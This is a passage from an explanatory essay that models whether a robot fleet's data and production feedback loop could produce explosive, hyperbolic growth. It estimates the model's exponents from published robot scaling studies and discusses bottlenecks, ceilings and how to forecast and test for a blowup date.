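Data could avoid the limit if it were used for research. In a variant of the model, better forecasts help firms aim their innovations, and each innovation permanently raises quality. Each improvement has a maximum size, but the improvements add up without limit. Quality grows at most linearly if that maximum is fixed, but could grow exponentially if each improvement multiplies quality instead. So the variant sustains growth without a blowup.

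A robot company probably has both kinds of data. Some recordings are used to train an arm to stop spilling rice, which reduces an error that is already small. Engineers can learn from others why a gripper fails, which may lead to a new gripper that can do jobs the old one couldn't. We can infer little about this second use from the limit on forecasting.

In the automation model of Farboodi and colleagues, productivity has no upper limit because it is proportional to one divided by the error. But even a small amount of unavoidable error restores the limit.

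The loop with a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and c = 5 has a product of 1.2, so it blows up. Suppose the robots now make errors 10% of the time, and more data can bring that rate down toward 1% but no lower. The local value of b is then 0.27 and the product is 1.08, so the loop still looks explosive. After the data have grown sevenfold, the error rate is 6%, b has fallen to 0.25 and the product is exactly 1. From then on the fleet's growth slows. The 1% floor stops the blowup almost at once, even though it is far below any error rate the company has seen.

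### Tasks left to people

The exponents can also fall because robots do only part of the work. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The earlier estimate that n is about 0.5 when robots do half the work assumed Cobb-Douglas production, where σ is 1. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

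Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links" and use a σ of 0.3 for the US economy. Suppose σ is also 0.3 in a robot factory where robots do tasks that account for half the cost, and the amount of human work stays the same. Doubling the robots' work raises output by about 25% and lowers n from 0.5 to 0.17. A tenfold increase raises output by 34% and leaves n below 0.005. No amount of robot work can raise output by more than 35%.

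Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to the whole economy. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. Half of all human work is worth a third of output. If AI did that half with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5. It would more than triple at σ = 0.75 and become infinite at σ = 1. An error in σ can therefore matter more than any error in a, b or c.

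These figures assume that workers don't move between tasks. If robots took over 95% of equally important tasks, output at σ = 0.3 would rise about 3.6-fold. Moving the replaced workers to the remaining 5% would multiply output by another 20, which is the gain Binder counted for an industrial economy. After that, output could rise only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the same problem in AI research. If AI agents can help with some parts of research but not others, a shortage of people weakens the effect of better AI on further progress. A shortage of computing power could do the same, since AI companies use much of theirs to test ideas.

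People can also slow a data loop when they act as its teachers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that humans may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for AI systems that are better than they are, but adds that AI agents doing research can change something and see whether it helps. A robot that learns from its own attempts has a similar advantage, at least until it needs a person to clear its workspace.

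### How fast automation must advance

Human tasks hold growth back permanently only if robots stop taking them over. Davidson and colleagues concluded in their paper on automated research that fast enough automation could offset this bottleneck. A short calculation shows how fast automation must be for a fleet.

Suppose robots are so plentiful that only human work limits output. If people do a share h of the tasks and all workers move to those tasks, output is proportional to h^(−1/(1 − σ)). Suppose also that h is proportional to C^(−μ), so it shrinks as robots improve, and μ measures how quickly better robots take over human tasks. Output then rises as C^(μ/(1 − σ)), so the exponent c is μ/(1 − σ) and n is zero.

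If robots take over no new tasks, μ and c are both zero, so the loop product is zero, however good the robots become at the tasks they already do. With a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and σ = 0.3, the product exceeds one only if μ is above about 2.9, which means each doubling of capability would have to remove about 87% of the remaining human tasks. This is a demanding condition, since with σ = 0.3 each doubling takes ten times as much data.

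*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar condition for AI research:

λμ/(1 − σ) > β

Here λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.3, μ must exceed 0.7, so each doubling of technology has to remove at least 38% of the human-only tasks. If this condition fails, growth slows and people become the limiting factor. The paper adds that the number of automated researchers must also grow fast enough, since making each AI system more capable isn't sufficient by itself.

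The bottleneck might partly correct itself. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, machines go where they are most useful, which, when tasks are complements, means the tasks holding back the rest. They collect data as they work, so performance on these tasks improves too. Automation then advances quickly enough to outweigh the slowdown caused by the tasks not yet automated. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another and the returns to data were high, machines might instead concentrate on the tasks they already did well, and automation could stall. This self-correction also requires robots that can at least attempt the difficult task, because a robot that can't open a fuse box collects no data on rewiring a house.

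Some historical evidence suggests that automating new tasks matters more than improving machines on tasks already automated. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had improved just as fast, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Their approximate formula implies that growth explodes if the share of tasks done by people shrinks by more than about 1.75% a year. They use a rate of 1.7% for US private business, which would put the economy very close to the threshold.

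That closeness deserves some suspicion because Jones and Tonetti got their automation rates by asking ChatGPT which tasks were automated in which years, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rates were half as high, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### The simulated delay

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future with two rates of machine improvement. In one simulation, machines keep improving at the rate they have across US private business. Growth per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant.

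In their runs of this version, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, falls to about 0.5% a year if people always keep 3% of tasks, and heads slowly towards 19% a year if the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Yet the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the results as explosive growth with a 75-year delay.

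In the other version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. This takes about 40 years of simulated time, while Osgood's integral for a single equation with the same starting growth and an exponent of 2.06 gives only 23 years. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slower explosion to the weak links, which take about 40 years to automate away, but they note that the single equation only roughly approximates their model.

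The figures are provisional. In May, Jones (2026) presented a newer run in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in which growth in the fast version reached 13% instead of just under 10%, but the summary was still "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" Jones's example of a slow transformation is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a robot car race in 2005. A robot fleet could be slow for the same reason, since a machine that does 19 of the 20 jobs on a production line still needs someone standing next to it.

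### A long hyperbolic stretch before a ceiling

These limits may not appear early. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots follows dN/dt = kN^1.2 and first doubles after two years, and would therefore blow up after about 15.5 years. A second fleet follows the same equation, except that its growth is multiplied by (1 − N/K), where K is the maximum fleet size of one billion robots.

| Year | Robots without a ceiling | Robots with a ceiling |
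|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183,000 | 183,000 |
| 13 | 10 million | 9.8 million |
| 14 | 137 million | 117 million |
| 15 | 47 billion | 910 million |
| 15.5 | infinite | 990 million |

The hyperbolic equation is accurate to within about 2% for 13 years, while the fleet grows by four orders of magnitude. Statistical tests on the fleet's history up to that point would probably not detect the ceiling. If a modeller rejected the equation because it goes to infinity and instead fitted an exponential to the first two years, they would predict about 90,000 robots in year 13 and be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

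The blowup date is also a good forecast of when the second fleet nears its limit. When the first fleet reaches infinity, the second is at 99% of its limit. Hyperbolic growth covers the last few orders of magnitude so quickly that the date hardly depends on the limit, provided the limit is far above the starting size.

A ceiling that takes effect gradually leaves less room for growth, because it weakens the returns long before capability reaches its maximum. In the earlier example, a 1% error rate pulled the loop product below one after only a sevenfold increase in data. Delays would also interfere sooner than a shortage of room. Both fleets in the table start growing faster than 100% a year between years 10 and 11, so if each round of the loop takes a year, the continuous equation already overstates both fleets while they have fewer than 300,000 robots.

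## Estimating the exponents from real robot fleets

How long a real fleet could follow a hyperbolic path depends on a, b and c, whose values have so far been invented. A modeller can estimate each returns exponent as the slope from a regression of the logarithm of output on the logarithm of input, with everything else held fixed. This is hard with robots because nobody can count usable data directly and most companies change their fleet, software and prices at the same time. Most robot studies report how often the robot fails, so the most convenient measure of capability is the number of attempts per failure.

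### From fleet size to usable data

Suppose N robots add usable data at a rate proportional to N^a. After a time t, the stock of data is proportional to tN^a, and capability is proportional to (tN^a)^b. Capability then rises with recording time with exponent b and with fleet size with exponent ab, so dividing the second exponent by the first gives a. A modeller can also estimate a by measuring how long fleets of different sizes take to reach the same capability. They all need the same amount of usable data, so the time is proportional to N^(−a).

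The experiments in *SOP* allow both calculations. In grocery restocking, one, two and four robots took 173.6, 126.5 and 71.7 minutes to reach 80% success, which gives an a of about 0.64. With linear scaling, four robots would have needed 43 minutes, though the paper calls the measured scaling near-linear. After three hours the success rates were 80.5%, 88.7% and 92.5%, so attempts per failure grew as fleet size to the power 0.69. For the four-robot fleet, attempts per failure grew as recording time to the power of about 1.07. Dividing 0.69 by 1.07 gives a second estimate of a, about 0.65. The two estimates agree partly because both use the four-robot run.

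Three small fleets are weak evidence, and the two doublings give different values of a, 0.46 for the first and 0.82 for the second. Any fixed delay, such as the time to train on new recordings, makes the estimate of a too low, because extra robots don't shorten the delay. A fleet of four is also too small to run out of new situations, so a could be lower for a large fleet. Wang and colleagues trained more robots but kept the fleet at 16 throughout, so their results can't separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of time.

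Learning from human corrections can make the exponent negative, as it did for stool assembly in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. The trained model failed 24 of 120 test attempts with a fleet of four or eight robots, and 44 with a fleet of 16.

Faults also affect a. During the 96-robot run, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but each robot restarted by itself and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its time. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet, doubling the fleet would have doubled both the number of faults and the number of robots each one stopped, so the share of time lost would have roughly doubled and a would have fallen as the fleet grew.

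### Whether early deployments bring anything new

The largest disagreement about *a* is over how much robots can learn from the jobs available to them today. Praxis Currents' *Moneyball for Physical AI*, an essay on the economics of robot data, describes both sides. Evan Beard of the robot maker Standard Bots argues for deploying robots early and learning from what happens on the job. Kyle Vedder replies that the customers willing to pay for early robots have unusually predictable workplaces, so their robots record little that is new.

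Praxis Currents mostly agrees with Vedder and compares a deployment to an oil well. In its model, the useful information from a site approaches a limit as 1 − e^(−x), where x is the amount of recording divided by the amount that covers most of what happens there. The local exponent from recordings to useful information falls from 0.95 at x = 0.1 to 0.58 at x = 1 and 0.16 at x = 3. The essay doesn't fit this curve to any fleet, and it makes an exception for sites where the work keeps changing.

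An experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), reported in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, supports the general idea. They recorded people using a handheld gripper to pour water and arrange computer mice in up to 32 places, with a different object in each. They then trained robots on parts of the recordings and tested them in new places with new objects. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 pairs of places and objects, 800 with 16 pairs and 1,600 with 32, which is about 50 demonstrations per pair in each case.

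The exponent a depends mostly on where the new robots go. If a company doubles its fleet by opening twice as many sites, each as unusual as the earlier ones, a is about 1. If it puts the second thousand robots beside the first thousand, a may be close to zero. If doubling the fleet brings 50% more distinct sites, a is 0.58. Beard and Vedder could both be right, about different companies. A company can also choose which recordings to use. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier driving study in which adding rare situations helped more than adding random ones. Choosing rare situations makes each recording more valuable, but it raises a only if larger fleets keep meeting new ones.

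A value of a between 0.45 and 1 seems reasonable for a company that keeps finding new kinds of customer, but that range would be too high for one that doesn't.

### From fleet size to reliability in one step

When the robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* learned from their own successful attempts, each collected data for the same length of time, so regressing attempts per failure on fleet size gives a times b directly. Each failure count in the table comes from 120 test attempts on two robots that had collected no training data.

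| Task | Robots in the fleet | Failures in 120 attempts | Exponent (a times b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packaging | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 96 | 59, 35, 16, 9, 6, 2 | 0.99 |
| Phone charging | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 72, 12, 6, 3 | 1.48 |
| Clothes folding | 4, 8, 16 | 20, 7, 2 | 1.66 |
| Stool assembly | 8, 16, 32 | 30, 9, 8 | 0.95 |
| Flower arrangement | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 1, 1 | 1.0 |

These exponents are high. If ab is 1, any c above 1 would put the loop over the threshold. The phone-packaging estimate is the most reliable because it covers a 24-fold range of fleet sizes, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.25. Without the 96-robot fleet, whose result is based on two failures, the slope is 0.86.

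The exponent is probably lower over the life of a fleet. On all five tasks, training with the smallest fleet left the robots less reliable than at the start. On phone packaging, the starting model failed 25 times and the model trained with four robots failed 59 times. Part of the slope therefore comes from larger fleets avoiding this damage. Leaving out the fleets that reduced reliability hardly changes the slope for phone packaging, but lowers it to 1.0 for phone charging and 0.17 for stool assembly.

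Computing power also grew with the fleet, because the researchers used one training worker for every four robots and each worker kept its own store of recent recordings. Each run lasted one day and taught one task on a bench. A company whose robots must learn a new customer's products every month needs a different exponent.

### From error rates to attempts per failure

Most studies of b report how the failure rate per attempt, f, falls as the amount of data, D, grows. If f is proportional to D^(−α), then attempts per failure, 1/f, is proportional to D^α. So b equals α, the error slope with its sign reversed.

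If an article gives only two success rates, S₁ and S₂, for data sets of size D₁ and D₂, the exponent is

b = ln[(1 − S₁)/(1 − S₂)] / ln(D₂/D₁)

*EgoScale* (2026) trained robots on video of people using their hands, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. Increasing the video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours raised average task completion from 0.30 to 0.71. The shortfall from full completion shrank from 0.70 to 0.29, a factor of 2.4, while the data grew 20-fold, so b is ln 2.4 / ln 20, or about 0.29.

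The time between failures is the number of attempts per failure multiplied by the length of an attempt. If that length is constant, the exponent is the same for both measures. But in *SOP*, training also roughly doubled the number of attempts the robots finished per hour. A robot that works twice as fast and fails equally often per attempt has half the time between failures, though its owner is better off. Attempts per failure avoids this problem but doesn't account for speed, so speed has to enter the estimate of c separately.

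If adding data can't bring the failure rate f below some floor E, b is smaller than the fitted slope α. The local exponent is then α(1 − E/f), so a fitted slope of 0.28 becomes 0.19 if a third of the present failures are permanent.

### What the robot studies give for b

In the broadest source, *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, model size or computing power. Across 131 experiments, the data exponent for the error rate averaged 0.276, with a 95% interval of 0.236 to 0.317. At the median exponent of 0.217, halving the error rate takes about 24 times as much data.

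The average combines an exponent of 0.389 for tasks that the robots had trained on with one of 0.155 for new tasks. A fleet that keeps doing the same jobs is closer to 0.389, and one that needs new kinds of job to keep growing is closer to 0.155.

Sartor and Thompson analysed only exponents between 0 and 1, which left out 13% of the experiments. That filter would have removed the phone-charging and clothes-folding results from the fleet table, as well as any experiment in which more data made performance worse, so the direction of the bias isn't clear. They also fitted a curve with three adjustable numbers to experiments with as few as three data points. Such a curve can usually pass through all three points exactly, so a good fit is little evidence for the power law.

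The exponent also depends on how much precision the job needs. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on different numbers of demonstrations, for example 200 to 2,000. For putting a peg in a hole, the exponent was 0.72 with a clearance of 10 millimetres and 0.19 with 4 millimetres. For stacking narrow blocks, it fell from 0.26 to 0.06 as the blocks got narrower. At 0.72, halving the failures takes 2.6 times as much data, and at 0.06 it takes about 100,000 times as much. They estimated a limit for each system, about 2.35 millimetres for the peg, below which, by their formula, no amount of data would be enough. Better sensors, such as a camera on the wrist, moved the limit. A company might therefore overcome a low b by changing the hardware, though this could make some of its old recordings useless.

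The next table lists the exponents for attempts per failure. For Lin and colleagues, the measure is the shortfall from a full score, and the exponents are as quoted by Sartor and Thompson.

| Study | What varied | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson, all experiments | typically 10 times more data | 0.28 |
| The same, real robots only | the same | 0.36 |
| The same, new tasks only | the same | 0.16 |
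| Lin and colleagues | 1 to 32 places or objects | 0.45–0.84 |
| Xu and colleagues, loosest tolerances | number of demonstrations | 0.26–0.72 |
| The same, tightest tolerances | the same | 0.06–0.19 |
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | 0.29 |
| *SOP*, human demonstrations | 80 to 160 hours | 0.13 |

The last row comes from an experiment that compared two kinds of data. Doubling the human demonstrations raised success only from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice in which people corrected the robots' mistakes raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The illustrative b of 0.3 is near the middle of the evidence, but a particular company's exponent could be half or twice that, depending on which recordings it counts as data.

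Several of these studies also measure something other than b. *EgoScale* uses human video, which anyone can film without owning a robot, so it shows only how robots respond to data in general, not to fleet data. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that published scaling laws mostly describe training before deployment, more varied training data or extra computation during a task. They do not directly describe a working robot that keeps turning new experience into lasting skills.

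### Logarithmic fits

Many of the 2026 studies report a "log-linear" law, in which each tenfold increase in data changes the result by the same amount. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for success rates in simulation after training on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video. Success rates changed more with each tenfold increase when the added video also covered more kinds of tasks and scenes.

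A logarithmic rise in the success rate can't be converted into a single b. Suppose every tenfold increase in data adds 15 percentage points to the success rate. Going from 50% to 65% gives an exponent of 0.15 for attempts per failure, while going from 80% to 95% gives 0.60. Another tenfold increase from 95% would give an impossible success rate of 110%. So a company whose success rate rises logarithmically can't assume that the loop will behave like the logarithmic case in the previous section, where the logarithm applied to the capability that drives production.

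A logarithm and a weak power law also look the same over short ranges. *EgoScale* reports an almost perfect logarithmic fit for its prediction error over a 20-fold range of data. An error proportional to D^(−0.1) would differ from a logarithmic fit by only about 1% in the middle of such a range. After another thousandfold increase in data, the error would be 37% of its original value under the power law and 14% under the logarithm.

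### Prediction error and task success

Testing real robots is slow, so many studies measure validation loss, which is a model's error in predicting recorded movements it hasn't seen. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compares models trained on 12.5% to 100% of about 20,000 hours of recordings and finds that the amount of data mattered more than model size. *UniWAM* (2026) varies robot data from 250 to 5,000 hours and finds that loss falls logarithmically. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a company announcement from November 2025, describes a power law for a model trained on up to 270,000 hours of real manipulation. The text gives the formula but no value for the exponent.

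Converting a loss exponent into b also requires knowing the percentage by which failures fall when loss falls by 1%. If loss falls as D^(−0.05) and each 1% fall in loss removes 4% of failures, b is 0.2. Few studies measure this percentage, and they disagree on whether it is stable. Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both rejected prediction error as a measure because it often didn't match how well the robots performed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which the model version with the lowest validation loss did significantly worse than the version with the most successes.

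*EgoScale*, *UniWAM* and Generalist AI, however, all report that success on real robots improved as loss fell. Both findings could be right. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, by researchers at Waymo, notes that earlier driving studies that found a mismatch had compared models with different designs. When the Waymo researchers made the model larger without changing its design, failures in simulated driving fell along with the loss. Loss is therefore a fair guide to whether more data are helping a given design, but not to the size of b.

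The Waymo study also shows why an exponent for computing power can't simply be substituted for b. Across 84 models, the researchers found that the best use of 100 times more computing was about 8 times more data and a model 18 times larger. Failures fell roughly as a power of computing. Since data grew as computing to the power 0.44, dividing the computing exponent by 0.44 gives an exponent for data, but this wrongly attributes the larger model's contribution to the data. The study also counts driving much faster or slower than a human did as a "failure", so its failure rate isn't a measure of crashes. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports that the coefficients depend heavily on the task and the design of the model, which is another reason not to borrow them.

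### From capability to production

None of these studies tracks orders or factory output, so none measures c. Any value for c is an assumption, and it affects the product as much as the better-studied exponents do.

Praxis Currents gives a rule of thumb that shows why c probably isn't constant. A company can start deploying a robot at about 95% success, with people handling the errors, but makes a profit only at about 99.5%. Suppose a robot earns 10 cents for each completed attempt and each failure costs $2. Over a thousand attempts, it loses $5 at 95% success, makes about $90 at 99.5% and about $99 at 99.95%. The first tenfold gain in reliability turns the loss into a profit, but the second raises the profit by only 11%. If orders were proportional to profit, c would be very large near the break-even point and about 0.04 afterwards.

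More reliable robots can also take on jobs where mistakes cost more. A job where each failure costs $20 needs about 200 attempts per failure to break even, and a job where each failure costs $200 needs about 2,000. If robots that reach 2,000 attempts per failure can do ten times as many jobs as robots that reach 200, c is about 1 over that range. A company could estimate c before building anything by asking possible customers how reliable a robot would have to be and how many they would then buy. Their answers would describe the total number of robots they want rather than yearly production, but the threshold is the same. If N itself is proportional to C^c, data grow as dD/dt = D^(abc), which blows up when abc is above one.

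Actual orders would be better evidence than a survey, but a simple regression of orders on reliability would probably mislead. The estimate of c will be too high if a company gives its best software and support to its largest customers, or if it cuts prices in the same month as it improves the robots. The estimate will be too low if the factory is already at full capacity, because orders then pile up without raising production. To avoid the first two problems, a company could release new software early at randomly chosen sites, keep prices the same everywhere and compare how many robots each group of customers orders over the next year. Orders from new customers would need a similar comparison between regions.

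### When the fleet and the model improve together

A company's own history is the easiest data to get and the most misleading. Suppose a fleet doubles every year, the true value of ab is 0.2, and better algorithms also raise attempts per failure by 30% a year. A regression over time then gives an exponent of 0.58, nearly three times the true value.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, shows how this happens. The company trained one model for more than eight months, and the model's prediction error kept falling. During that time the company added data and computing power and changed the architecture and algorithms. The falling error is good evidence of progress, but b can't be estimated from it because the company changed several things during the same run.

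A company with 1,000 robots can estimate the exponents from its existing recordings by training the same model design from scratch on those of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 randomly chosen robots, with the same computing power each time. The slope of attempts per failure against the number of robots, both on logarithmic scales, is ab. Repeating the training with all the robots but only an eighth, a quarter and half of the recording time gives b, and dividing ab by b gives a. The robots should be chosen by site, since two arms on one production line record much the same things. This takes computing power and test time, but no new robots.

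### Extrapolating a slope

The median experiment in Sartor and Thompson's collection varied the data by only a factor of ten. With the illustrative exponents, a fleet that grows from 1,000 robots to a million collects about 2,400 times as much data. That increase makes robots 1.6 times as reliable if the exponent is 0.06, and almost 700 times as reliable if it is 0.84. An error in the exponent that is hard to see in an experiment can therefore change a forecast greatly.

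Lin and colleagues extrapolated their law to predict that mouse arrangement would reach 99% of the full score with 1,191 pairs of places and objects, 37 times as many as they had tested. They left testing this prediction to future work. They also had too few data points to tell whether part of the error was permanent, in which case more than 1,191 pairs would be needed.

*RoboJEPA* (2026) tested an extrapolation for models that predict an internal summary of what a robot's cameras will see. It fitted several curves to the errors of models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters and used them to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. A power law whose exponent changes with computing power predicted two to three times more accurately than one with a constant exponent. This result concerns computing power, not data, but it shows that a constant exponent can be less accurate even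 over a modest extrapolation.

### Using different measures for b and c

Ma and colleagues also report a test on real robots, in which adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised average success on 20 untrained tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%. In this test, the exponent depends on the measure used. It is 0.30 for the success rate, but only 0.10 for attempts per failure.

Suppose the improvement had also doubled orders for the robot. Then c would be 1.64 for the success rate and 4.9 for attempts per failure, and b times c would be 0.49 on either measure. Taking b from the success rate and c from attempts per failure would give 1.46, and the reverse would give 0.16. With a at 1, mixing the measures could by itself put the same company on either side of the threshold.

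### The range of the loop product

The table combines the ranges for a company whose robots keep moving into new jobs. The low value of b is close to the figure for new tasks, and the high value is close to the figure for the loosest tolerance in *The Curse of Precision*. The values of c are assumptions. Under them, a tenfold gain in attempts per failure multiplies production by about 3, 10 or 100.

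| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1 |
| b | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.7 |
| c (assumed) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Loop product | 0.03 | 0.21 | 1.4 |

The product is unlikely to be at either extreme, because all three exponents would have to be low or high together. If each exponent's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and normally distributed on a log scale, the product has a 90% range of about 0.07 to 0.65. The illustrative product of 0.48 is in the upper part of that range.

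The next table gives the rough chance that the product exceeds 1 − n, the threshold for a fleet that helps build or pay for new robots. It covers the assumed range of c and a range twice as high.

| n | Product needed | Chance if c is 0.5–2 | Chance if c is 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | above 0.5 | 10% | 41% |
| 0.9 | above 0.1 | 87% | 98% |

These percentages are only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate them, but the pattern is fairly robust. A data loop alone probably doesn't meet the condition, but a fleet that already nearly reproduces itself probably needs only a weak data loop to meet it. Raising n from 0 to 0.9 has a far larger effect than doubling c.

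A company that does a single job could get a different answer. If the exponents from *Learning from Fleet Experience* apply, ab is about 1 and the loop product is about equal to c, so the assumed range for c of 0.5 to 2 falls on both sides of the threshold even when n is 0. Even if the loop product started above the threshold, it probably wouldn't stay there. The phone-packaging robots already failed only about once in 60 attempts, and at that slope, robots in a fleet a thousand times larger would fail about once in 60,000. Long before the fleet grew that large, further improvements in packaging would give phone factories little reason to buy more robots, and c would be close to zero.

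In the broader estimate, b accounts for about half of the uncertainty in the product, c for about two-fifths and a for the rest. A robot company could estimate b more precisely within weeks by retraining its model on subsets of its recordings. Doing the same for c would take at least as long as customers take to decide whether to order more robots.

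## Calculating a blowup date and checking it against observed growth

Once a company has estimated its exponents, it needs only the fleet's present growth rate to calculate when the equation reaches infinity. As the section on several loops showed, a growth rate g that changes as (m − 1)g² makes 1/g fall by m − 1 every year. If m is above 1, then 1/g reaches zero after

T = 1/((m − 1)g)

years. For the illustrative loop (a = 0.8, b = 0.3, c = 2, product 0.48), m − 1 is (n − 0.52)/1.6, where n is the self-production exponent. Suppose the fleet grows at 50% a year. With n = 0.6, m is 1.05 and the blowup comes after 40 years. With n = 0.7 it comes after about 18 years, and with n = 0.5 it never comes.

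The 50% here is a continuous rate, which makes a fleet 65% larger after a year. If a company's fleet grows 50% each year, g is only about 41%, and the 40 years become 49. Scrapping also changes the date. If the company builds robots at 60% a year and scraps 10%, the longer formula from the section on losses gives 36 years. The formula also assumes that the fleet is on its long-run path, which isn't true of a company with very little data or a large archive from pilot projects.

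### How little the date may matter

A 10% error in g moves the date by about 10%. Errors in m matter much more, because the formula divides by m − 1, which may be close to zero. With n at 0.6, the low end of the previous section's 90% range for the loop product (0.07 to 0.65) gives no blowup, while the high end gives one about 16 years away.

The time the fleet takes to become F times larger is less sensitive:

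t = T(1 − F^(−(m − 1)))

This is Osgood's integral with a finite size as its upper limit. The table applies it to a fleet that initially grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year.

| n | m | Growth rate after 10 years | Years to a 10,000-fold larger fleet | Years to blowup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 47% | 19.5 | never |
| 0.52 | 1 | 50% | 18.4 | never |
| 0.55 | 1.019 | 55% | 16.9 | 107 |
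| 0.6 | 1.05 | 67% | 14.8 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 1.113 | 114% | 11.5 | 18 |

At m = 1.05, the fleet grows 10,000-fold in 14.8 years, compared with 18.4 years at a constant growth rate. A company that began with 1,000 robots would then have 10 million, and the blowup would still be 25 years away. The company's plans for those 15 years would be much the same whether or not it expected a blowup.

The blowup date is more useful to a planner when m is well above 1. At m = 1.25, the fleet has grown 10,000-fold when 90% of the time to blowup has passed, so the date is a fair estimate of when the fleet becomes enormous.

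Recalculating the date each year is a simple check on m. If the assumed m is right, the date stays the same. If the fleet is really growing exponentially and the modeller assumes that m is 1.05, the calculated blowup is always 40 years away.

### When growth comes in random steps

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, replace the single date with a range of possible dates. They model AI software improving itself with the same equation, but with software quality in place of the fleet. Quality rises in steps, each multiplying it by a fixed factor. The wait for the next step is random, like the wait for a radioactive atom to decay, and gets shorter on average as quality rises.

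Randomness does not change the threshold, and above it a blowup is certain, but the date can vary a great deal. In the example, m is 1.39 and quality initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, so the smooth equation blows up after 16.65 months. The first three columns of the table show what happens when growth comes in steps.

| Each step multiplies quality by | Mean months to blowup | 90% range | Steps needed to detect acceleration | Growth by then | Mean months left |
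|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 3.6-fold | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 17-fold | 5.6 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 512-fold | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 100,000-fold | 0.3 |

Long and short waits average out over many small steps. If there are only a few large steps, the first few waits take up most of the total time, so one slow step at the start can delay all the later ones.

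The forecast's relative precision stays the same as the blowup approaches. When each step is a doubling, the expected time left is 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times, whatever has happened so far. Someone who needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready therefore has to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average. In this model, a plan tied to the doubling time makes more sense than one tied to a calendar date.

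These ranges assume that m is known. Uncertainty about m gives the blowup date a very long tail, because the blowup takes more than t years whenever m − 1 is below 1/(gt). Suppose a fleet grows at 50% a year and m is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.1. The median time to blowup is 40 years, with a 10% chance of more than 200 years and a 1% chance of more than 2,000. The mean is infinite, even though a blowup is certain. Li and colleagues prove that this happens whenever values of m just above 1 are possible in this way, so a forecaster should give a median and a range rather than an average date.

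### How early acceleration shows

The last three columns of the table come from a test that distinguishes accelerating growth from steady exponential growth. Li and colleagues assume an idealized observer who sees each step and its exact time, knows how fast steps arrived at the start, and knows how much faster they would arrive if growth were accelerating. After a set number of steps, the observer decides once which kind of growth is occurring, and may be wrong at most 5% of the time in either case.

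If growth comes in 1% steps, the observer can decide between the two hypotheses while about 60% of the expected time remains, but if each step is a doubling, less than a tenth remains by then. The early waits between steps are almost the same under both hypotheses and later ones differ increasingly, so the evidence grows roughly as the cube of the number of steps.

Acceleration would be harder to see in a fleet with m = 1.05, where doubling the number of robots raises the growth rate by only 3.5%. By the paper's approximate formula, such a fleet would have to become about 160 times larger before this observer could decide if it grew in 1% steps. If it grew in 10% steps, as it might through very large orders, it would have to become nearly 50,000 times larger.

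A real observer would probably need longer. Li and colleagues expect the test to need about 1.6 times as many steps if the starting pace is unknown, though they haven't proved this. They also point out that nobody has measured the size of a step and that their model leaves out shortages of computing power and data, so their numbers are best read as the limits of an ideal test in an idealised model.

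### The slope test

A more practical test uses the fleet's own history. Taking logarithms of dN/dt = kN^m gives

log(dN/dt) = log k + m log N

A graph of the logarithm of yearly growth against the logarithm of fleet size is therefore a straight line with slope m.

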